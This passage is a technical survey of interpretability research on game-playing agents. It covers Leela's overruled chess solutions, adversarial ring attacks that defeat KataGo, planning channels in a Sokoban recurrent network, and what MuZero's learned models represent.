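A network may compute a good plan but not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela would choose after each layer by passing that layer's activations straight to the network's output stage. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, end in checkmate.

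The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. The square of the third move had an unusually large effect, the same attention weight mattered, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's other output, its value estimate, was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. In CoinRun, too, the part of a network that evaluated situations and the part that chose actions had learned different things.

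About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour caution, meaning a well-protected king and few threats from the opponent. They calculated how the activations in one late layer would have to change for Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted them in that direction. Leela then found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random shifts of the same kind had much less effect.

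Steering the network towards aggressive play could help even where look-ahead had found nothing, because aggressive play tends to work in puzzles. With steering, the network solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The evidence that look-ahead was working strengthens the case that the network had found solutions and then overruled them.

When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training objective was not at fault. Such positions were probably too rare in training for the network to learn an exception to a heuristic that usually works.

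### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent can capture it by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Judging which groups are safe is one of the most basic skills in the game.

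KataGo's engineers gave it more help than AlphaZero had, adding some hand-written inputs and auxiliary losses, including one that trains the network to predict which player will own each point on the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, still trained an attacker that consistently beats KataGo. The attacker learned as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

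An earlier attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, a new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then gradually surrounds the group. KataGo could save the group but doesn't react in time. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

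Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3%. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Search helps because it can reveal the capture before it happens, but the network guides the search and evaluates the positions the search reaches, and it evaluates those incorrectly too.

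The attacker is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo program online without computer help. People have also used the method against other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Separate teams trained these programs, so an unlucky random seed in KataGo can't explain the weakness.

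Wang and colleagues looked for where the misjudgment might arise by comparing KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activations were fairly similar after layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply after layer 26. The team then gave the board with the complete ring to both the original network and a later version that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. The two networks differed in much the same channels, which suggests that the extra training changed how the network handles rings at that point. A difference in activations between the two boards isn't in itself an error, so showing that these channels cause the misjudgment would require an intervention.

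KataGo's superhuman results were good evidence that it could tell a safe group from a doomed one, but only in the positions that strong players normally reach. Self-play didn't expose the weakness, even though each side benefits from exploiting the other's mistakes, because both sides were KataGo. They misjudged the same positions, and neither had learned to steer the game towards a ring. As with the cheese that rarely moved, positions that seldom occur barely affect the average result, so an agent can win nearly every game while its representation is badly wrong about those positions.

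### Repairing one failure at a time

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again, still by capturing rings.

The developers kept adding positions as players found new versions of the trick, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the resulting networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of this work by the research organisation FAR AI, a newly trained ring attacker still won most games at a strong setting. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones needlessly.

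| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ring training | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Same attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Same attacker after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
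| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |

These rates don't show whether KataGo became more or less robust between May and December 2023, because the attackers differed. Beating one attacker is also poor evidence that a network can beat the next. The May 2023 network won all 50 games against the original attacker at 32 visits, but lost almost half its games to a retrained version of that attacker despite using far more search.

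Tseng and colleagues also tried two broader defences. They trained KataGo against a series of increasingly strong attackers and, separately, replaced its image filters with a vision transformer, which divides the board into sections and relates them through attention. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, variants of the ring attack beat both defences. Image filters therefore can't be the only reason that Go networks misjudge rings.

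Wang and colleagues found that attacking the defended network took more computing power for each gain in win rate, so a lot more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. But the developers could add ring positions to the training only because an attacker had shown them what to add, and they had no examples of the two-stone gift until another attacker discovered it.

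## Sokoban: a plan inside an agent not built to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. An agent trained on it learned to plan from the game's rewards alone, whereas Leela had a search program's results to imitate. Researchers read the agent's plans from its activations and redirected it by changing those activations. They then traced much of the planning to particular weights.

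### Pushes that the agent can't undo

The board has 8 × 8 squares, some of them walls, and usually four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time. If it walks into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box that it pushes into a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

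In Sokoban, a push can put a box on a target and still make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of boards where this can happen. Each has a corridor with a single entrance and a box and a target at its far end. A second target is in the entrance, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. The agent can push the second box onto the target in one move, but the box then blocks the corridor and the agent can never reach the other one. To solve the level, it has to push the nearby box out of the way first.

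The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. By making the blocking push, the agent therefore gains a point immediately but forfeits the 10 points for finishing the level.

### A memory shaped like the board

Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. It is a recurrent network whose memory is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square in each of its three layers. To update a square's activations, a layer uses the current picture, the layer before it and its own earlier activations, mostly from the 3 × 3 block around that square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. After the third tick, its output layers compute the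 action probabilities and a value estimate.

The DRC is model-free, so it has no simulator of the game and no built-in routine for trying out moves. AlphaZero has both, and a later program, MuZero, plans with an explicit learned model. Bush and colleagues trained their DRC with an actor and a critic for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

Guez and colleagues had noticed that a DRC solves more levels if it has to stand still for the first few steps while its network keeps running. Planning might explain this, but so might learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

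### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan as a map, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it. They proposed two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the game ended.

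Their smallest probes were linear and read one layer's 32 activations for one square. Each probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values (classes). The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

Because the answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be accurate without learning anything useful. The researchers therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

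For the class "left", precision P is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. Averaging over the five classes gives these scores:

| What the probe reads | Agent's moves, one square | Agent's moves, 3 × 3 squares | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board itself | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
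| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A probe this small can't solve Sokoban, so the network must have predicted where boxes will go. Reading a 3 × 3 block improves the board probes a lot and the activation probes only a little, which suggests that the network stores most of its predictions about a square at that square.

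Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the small probes but did only slightly better than probes of the raw board. The network evidently doesn't store its plan as a list of moves, or at least not one that a linear probe can read.

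### Watching the plan change

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some arrows are missing or wrong, more often in the agent's own path than in the box routes. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several can grow at once.

The plans also change. On one board, the first planned route took a box through a corridor, but the agent could not have reached the side it needed to push from. A few ticks later, the plan had switched to a longer route. On other boards, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed on only some boards.

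The researchers chose these examples from boards they had designed, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen. But plans also improved on average. In 1,000 games where the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' F1 scores rose across the 15 extra ticks.

On the corridor boards, waiting gives the agent time to extend its plan. When the corridor is 14 squares long, the agent normally makes the blocking push. If it has to wait first, its planned path grows back from the far end of the corridor to the entrance. The plan for the nearby box then changes, and the agent pushes the box aside. To solve at least half of the boards, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was two squares long, two steps of waiting when it was ten, and three when it was 14.

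### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 boards with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally took the short option. The researchers then steered the network by adding the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

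| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied widely, so a few must have worked quite well, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. Random disturbance is less likely to explain the result of another test, because it would seldom make an agent play better. The agent solved none of 200 boards like the one with the corridor unaided, but it solved a large share of them when the researchers added the vector for "the agent steps here, heading into the corridor" to the entrance square in layer 2.

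Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on a DRC they had trained for 2 billion steps. They used hard levels from a standard collection and tried to change single moves. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time, and many of the failed attempts were for pushes that would have trapped the box. For the agent's own moves, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

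The agent's path was therefore easier to change than the boxes' routes in one study and much harder in the other. The tests differed a good deal, though. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes, at every step, on boards with two workable options. The agent's planned path also matters little while it is pushing a box, because the box's route already determines where the agent has to walk. In both studies, the plans for the boxes affected behaviour, but the studies are not fully independent because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both.

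### How a route grows

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) manually examined all 96 channels of the same 2-billion-step network. They found 59 "path channels": 20 that each represent box pushes in one direction, 10 that each represent the agent's moves in one direction, and 29 that combine several directions. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will be pushed right. Of the rest, some mark targets or pick out the next move, and 21 had no clear meaning.

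The researchers then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Doing this to the path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

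Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first is finished, then moves to a short-term one.

The channels interact through kernels, the small grids of weights that connect a square to its neighbours. In a simplified form with only two directions, and with y counted downwards, the rule for "box right" is

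right(x, y) ← k · right(x, y) + p · right(x − 1, y) + q · right(x + 1, y) + t · down(x, y − 1) − c · down(x, y) + s(x, y)

The terms with p and q extend a straight route forwards and backwards, and the term with t lets a route turn a corner. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to be straight. The term with k keeps an active square active, and the term with c makes the two directions suppress each other. The last term, s, comes mainly from the picture. It is positive beside boxes and targets, where routes start, and negative at obstacles.

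Suppose a box is at (1, 1) and its only target is at (3, 3), with open floor around them. The box can go right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. At first, the picture activates "right" and "down" at the box. It also activates "down" at (3, 2) and "right" at (2, 3), the two squares from which a push would put the box on the target. The routes then extend forward from the box to (2, 1) and (1, 2), and back from the target to (3, 1) and (1, 3), which completes both.

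The two routes conflict only at (1, 1), where the box can't go both ways. Each direction suppresses the other there, and "down" wins because this network happens to reinforce it slightly more. The other route then loses its support from the box. On a similar board with two equal routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw one route win within the first few steps. When they set the weights between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

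The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. If a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the q term passes the negative value back along the route, erasing it. On one board, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from erasing a route 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

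These kernels contain part of a world model, which is information the network can use to predict the effects of its actions. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Nobody gave the network this rule or trained it to predict the next board.

### A preference for the first route to connect

Taufeeque and colleagues found no weakening of the path channels' activations for longer routes, even though the reward penalises every step. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because its plan for that route is complete sooner.

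The researchers tested whether the network chooses the shorter route or the one that connects first. They started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left to fill and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network therefore uses which route connects first as a proxy for which is shorter. This proxy seems harmless in ordinary play, where the network always starts from a blank plan. The researchers could construct this test only because they knew how the routes grow.

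Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the network's planned routes faded before they were complete. With a replacement output stage that accepts boards of any size, the network could solve a simple zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 extended this to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

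### Pacing to gain time

If a plan takes several steps to form, an agent that has to move at every step must start moving before its plan is complete. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent often walked in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

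Several results suggest that the cycles give the network time to plan. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% when a cycle started, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere, and it then rose faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. New agents were also trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more they stood still, while the total time spent on cycles and standing still stayed about the same.

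Waiting for six steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, but it also made the agent fail some levels it would otherwise have solved. Training had apparently led the agent to pace in cycles to gain time when its plan was poor. However, a probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle did badly (F1 of 31%), so the network may have no specific feature for pacing.

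### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues describe the process as resembling a search that works from both ends and evaluates plans as it goes. But in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a separate value for each plan, and the waiting time a level needed was only weakly related to the work a standard search program had to do.

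The 2025 study weakens that conclusion, because it found competing routes at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of a route to a value estimate, and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The comparison to a value estimate is loose, since a route's strength reflects whether it connects and avoids walls but not how many steps it takes. Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the word requires, and the groups disagree about that much more than about what the network does.

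The two studies also differ on the value of probes. The 2025 study argues that probes pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. It reports that directly changing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. That difference is within the margin of error, and the probe's figure matches the 2024 result on hard levels. The gap is much larger for the agent's moves, at 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe.

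### Why this network was readable

The DRC is the most fully explained agent in these case studies, from the stored plan to the weights that build it. It helped a great deal that the DRC keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look and could draw what they found on the board. Bush and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work for many agents, such as simulated robots whose networks have no spatial layout. It also helped that the network is small, with 1.29 million weights, and that the game has simple, fixed rules, so researchers could build a new board for each question.

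The researchers also guessed the right concepts to test for. If they had tested only for lists of future moves, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. A sparse autoencoder might still have revealed the plan, but when Taufeeque and colleagues trained some in 2024, the autoencoders added little. The features the team could interpret were already present in single channels of the network, usually more cleanly.

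Four more DRCs trained from different seeds had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. Both research groups also found plans in an image network with no memory, which builds them layer by layer instead of tick by tick. Nobody has yet worked out that network's mechanism in the same detail.

Even in the DRC, some behavior remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and comes back, which can save steps, but the known mechanism doesn't account for when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan the agent follows for no apparent reason. On one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts a second box there, and keeps swapping the two without ever solving the puzzle.

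## MuZero: internal states trained only to predict reward, value and moves

The Sokoban agent formed plans without a separate model of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, has such a model and searches through it much as AlphaZero searches through real positions. But MuZero starts without the rules, and its training never compares the model's internal states with the game. Those states only have to produce correct predictions of reward, value and the move to play.

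### Three networks and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks that learn together:

s⁰ = h(recent observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The first network, h, turns observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an internal state s⁰. The second, g, takes an internal state and a possible action and computes a reward and the next internal state. The third, f, takes any internal state and computes the state's value and a probability for each move.

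To choose a move, MuZero runs a search like AlphaZero's from s⁰, with f supplying the move probabilities and values. Each time it reaches a move it hasn't tried, it runs g and f once and uses the results to update its estimates for the moves that led there. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games.

AlphaZero uses the real rules throughout its search to work out the next position, the legal moves and whether the game has ended. MuZero uses them only to check which moves are legal in the current position of the real game. Deeper in the search, it can include illegal moves, such as placing a Go stone on an occupied point, or continue after a player has won. Training limits the harm, because the prediction function f learns to give low probabilities to moves that never occur and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

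For training, the algorithm takes a recorded stretch of play and encodes only its first situation with h. It then applies g five times, using the actions that the agent really took, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ [ error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities ]

MuZero's training loss adds up the prediction errors for the first situation and the five predicted steps, plus a small penalty on large weights. The targets are the rewards received, an estimate of the return and the search's visit counts. No term in the loss compares an internal state with the next screen or board.

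MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the previous best agent on 42 of them. In Go, the learned model also worked well in much longer searches than those used in training. With ten seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations.

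### Value equivalence

Value equivalence applies the idea behind state abstractions to whole models of an environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it with the Bellman update, which takes any function v that gives each state a number and computes a new number by looking one step ahead:

(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

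The policy π chooses the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Write T for the update under the true model and T′ for the update under a learned one. The two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T v = T′ v for every π in Π and every v in V

Adding policies or functions to these sets can only rule models out. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model remains.

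*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the arbitrary functions with the policies' own value functions. A model now qualifies if it gives every policy in Π its correct value in every state. Many models can qualify even when Π contains all policies. If part of the state never affects those values, such as the background of an image, a model can predict anything about it. The paper also proves that planning with a model that values every deterministic policy correctly gives the best possible policy in the real environment. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper limit on the error in this kind of equivalence.

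### A lamp that stops being irrelevant

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green and keeps its colour throughout the attempt. One step takes the agent to a junction with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door gives 6, whatever the lamp's colour. With γ = 0.9, the value of going left is 10 at the junction and 9 in the hall. Unlike the lamp beside the maze's exit, this one provides no information about reward.

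Now take a model that loses the colour. It predicts a green lamp at the junction even when the lamp in the hall was red. For the policy "always go left", the Bellman update in the red hall is

true model: 0 + 0.9 × v(junction, red) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

learned model: 0 + 0.9 × v(junction, green) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

For "always go right", both models give 5.4. They are therefore value equivalent for these two policies and their value functions. V would distinguish the models only if it included a function such as u, which is 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green. The true update of u in the red hall is 0.9, but the learned model gives 0. No reward in training depends on a function like u.

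A policy could also go left on red and right on green. Its true value in the red hall is 9, but the learned model's estimate is 5.4, so the 2021 guarantee doesn't cover this model. Planning with the model still finds the best policy, because left is the better door under either colour.

Then the rule changes, and the left door pays nothing when the lamp is red. These are the values in the hall:

| | Lamp green | Lamp red | Average |
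|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy before the change | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After the change, agent still goes left | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| After the change, best policy that ignores colour | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| After the change, best policy that uses colour | 9 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

An agent whose internal state doesn't record the lamp's colour can't get beyond 5.4. More search won't help, and neither will retraining f, because f receives the same numbers for both lamps. Retraining h could recover the colour, since the lamp is still in the image, but h would have to learn to encode a feature that its earlier training didn't require.

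A network trained on MuZero's loss can drop the colour but doesn't have to, and one with spare capacity may keep it by accident. Experiments are needed to find out what trained MuZero networks keep.

### Predicted states drift away from encoded ones

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Only the car's position and speed matter, so an internal state of four numbers was enough, and they could plot these states in three dimensions. The encoded states largely preserved the layout of the real ones, although some regions were stretched or squeezed. States with similar values lay close together.

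The researchers then plotted one successful drive in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation with h. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and let g predict the rest from the car's actions. Nothing in the loss requires the two paths to match, and they separated, with the predicted states occupying a completely different region. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

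The drift doesn't have to hurt performance, since f can learn to compute the right values in both regions. The team tested this by showing agents the real situation only every few steps, so that they had to rely on predicted states in between. All the agents still solved the task when they saw the real situation only every tenth step. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the separation wastes data, because what f learns about encoded states may not carry over to predicted ones.

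They also tried two extra losses. One pulled each predicted state towards the encoded one, and the other trained a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the predicted state. Both made learning faster on Mountain Car, but neither helped on Cartpole, where rewards are frequent and an ordinary MuZero succeeded in about three quarters of runs. With the first loss, one agent kept solving Mountain Car after 200 steps without a real observation, though this test used only one training run per variant.

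### Plans unlike the agent's own behaviour

Matching states would matter less if the predicted rewards and values were reliable. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, checked this with 30 agents on Cartpole, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards that g predicted with those that the real game gave:

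error = | Σ γᵏ · (true reward − predicted reward) |

The error was close to zero for one or two steps of an agent's own behaviour, but it grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cartpole and of four in the other two games. The error tended to be larger for sequences that an agent was less likely to choose. In Cartpole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

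This limits how much MuZero can discover by planning. He and colleagues removed f's move probabilities from the search, so that it treated all actions alike, and replaced f's value estimates with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cartpole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the real game. When the researchers restored the move probabilities, the search stayed close to familiar behaviour and so made smaller errors. The move probabilities therefore save time and keep the search away from places where the model is wrong.

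An agent can also be slow to use information it has. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) gave Mountain Car two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. After training, they cut the reward of 4 to 1 and let the agent experience the change only near that end point. They then counted the training steps lost before the agent headed for the other end point when started from the middle. An ideal planner would lose none, because it has already learned the way there. MuZero lost about 2,200 at its best setting and 6,100 at its worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method with no model.

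The lost colour can't explain this delay, because the agent needed only position and speed, which it had already used to solve the original task. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero's predictions depend too much on its previous behaviour. In a small grid world, a simple model that predicted one step ahead lost 1,680 steps, while one that predicted five steps ahead under the agent's current policy lost 34,770.

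### Turning internal states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoded boards were accurate at first and became blurry by about 20 predicted steps. The Atari pictures were worse, with the ball missing in Breakout even before any prediction and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pacman. Over whole games, the predicted states stayed close to the real course of play in the board games, but in Atari only for about the five steps used in training.

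In one Gomoku search, the decoder also produced clear boards for legal positions and blurry boards for impossible ones, such as those after a move onto an occupied point. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of a game, which helps explain why searching past the end does little damage. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged values over many predicted states, as the search does. But this protection is limited, since scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move.

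Guei and colleagues modified MuZero by adding the decoder's error to the training loss, and for Atari they also added a loss that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones. Both losses shaped the internal states, so a clear picture of the stones doesn't show that ordinary MuZero would represent every stone. The modified agents played about as well as ordinary ones in most of the games, scoring 359 against 383 in Breakout and 19.7 against 20.1 in Pong, and rather better in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733). But similar scores don't imply similar representations, as the DQN and PPO networks in the maze showed.

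Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided this problem by training a decoder whose errors could not change the rest of the network. In the Procgen game Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from the ordinary MuZero's state for the current screen, but not from the state predicted five steps ahead. When they also trained the network on the reconstruction error, the decoder could still recover the position after five steps. This is the most direct evidence that value prediction alone can lose something a player would care about, but it comes from a visual comparison in two games, and the decoder might have missed information that was present in another form.

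### World models that predict the picture

Other agents learn a world model that predicts what they will see next. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of these, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols from a learned set of 512, and a transformer predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game and trained linear probes to predict positions and scores taken from the console's memory. These are the best r² scores on frames held out from the probes' training in Breakout:

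| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so those columns are weak evidence of what the models learned. Both models made the ball's position much easier to read than it is from the pixels, reaching at least 0.95 in Pong. In IRIS, most of the improvement came from the compression step, which already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02.

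Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that the model uses those directions as positions, because Zhang reported no comparison with random directions, and a larger shift in almost any direction might change the predictions more. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed and didn't check whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

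The vertical score of about 0.58 in Breakout is low for the object the whole game depends on. Predicting the picture doesn't guarantee a good representation of something small. If the lamp in the hall covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 picture, it accounts for 0.1% of the pixels, and a model can get its colour wrong with almost no increase in its reconstruction loss. Anand and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the worst pixel to their loss.

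### Reconstruction or value prediction

The case for value prediction is strongest when a model is too small to represent everything. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues tested models of limited capacity on small tasks, including finding a way through four rooms. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was most limited. The researchers also proved that the best next-state predictor of a given size can predict values incorrectly even when another model of that size predicts them exactly.

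With a larger network and varied levels, the extra detail can improve performance. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each Procgen game and tested it on new ones. Adding reconstruction raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the highest possible. Two other losses, which trained the model to predict or recognise its own future internal states, raised it to 0.64 and 0.63 without reconstructing pixels. With only ten training levels, such losses barely helped.

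New levels keep the old rules, however, whereas the rule changes in the lamp example. Anand and colleagues tested a closer case in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 45 tasks and tested them on others with different rewards. MuZero succeeded 17.7% of the time without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. With only ten training tasks, the figures were 26.5% and 25.0%. Reconstruction showed no clear advantage after further practice on the new tasks either. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty may be finding out what the new reward is. Similarly, an agent in the hall that had kept the lamp's colour would have to open the left door under a red lamp and get nothing before it could learn the new rule.

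## Language models: what reinforcement learning changes inside a pretrained network

The game-playing agents began with random weights, so training on the game had to produce every feature they used. A language model already has features for grammar, arithmetic, page layout and much else before reinforcement learning begins, because it has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers want to know which of these features reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens, and whether it creates any new ones.

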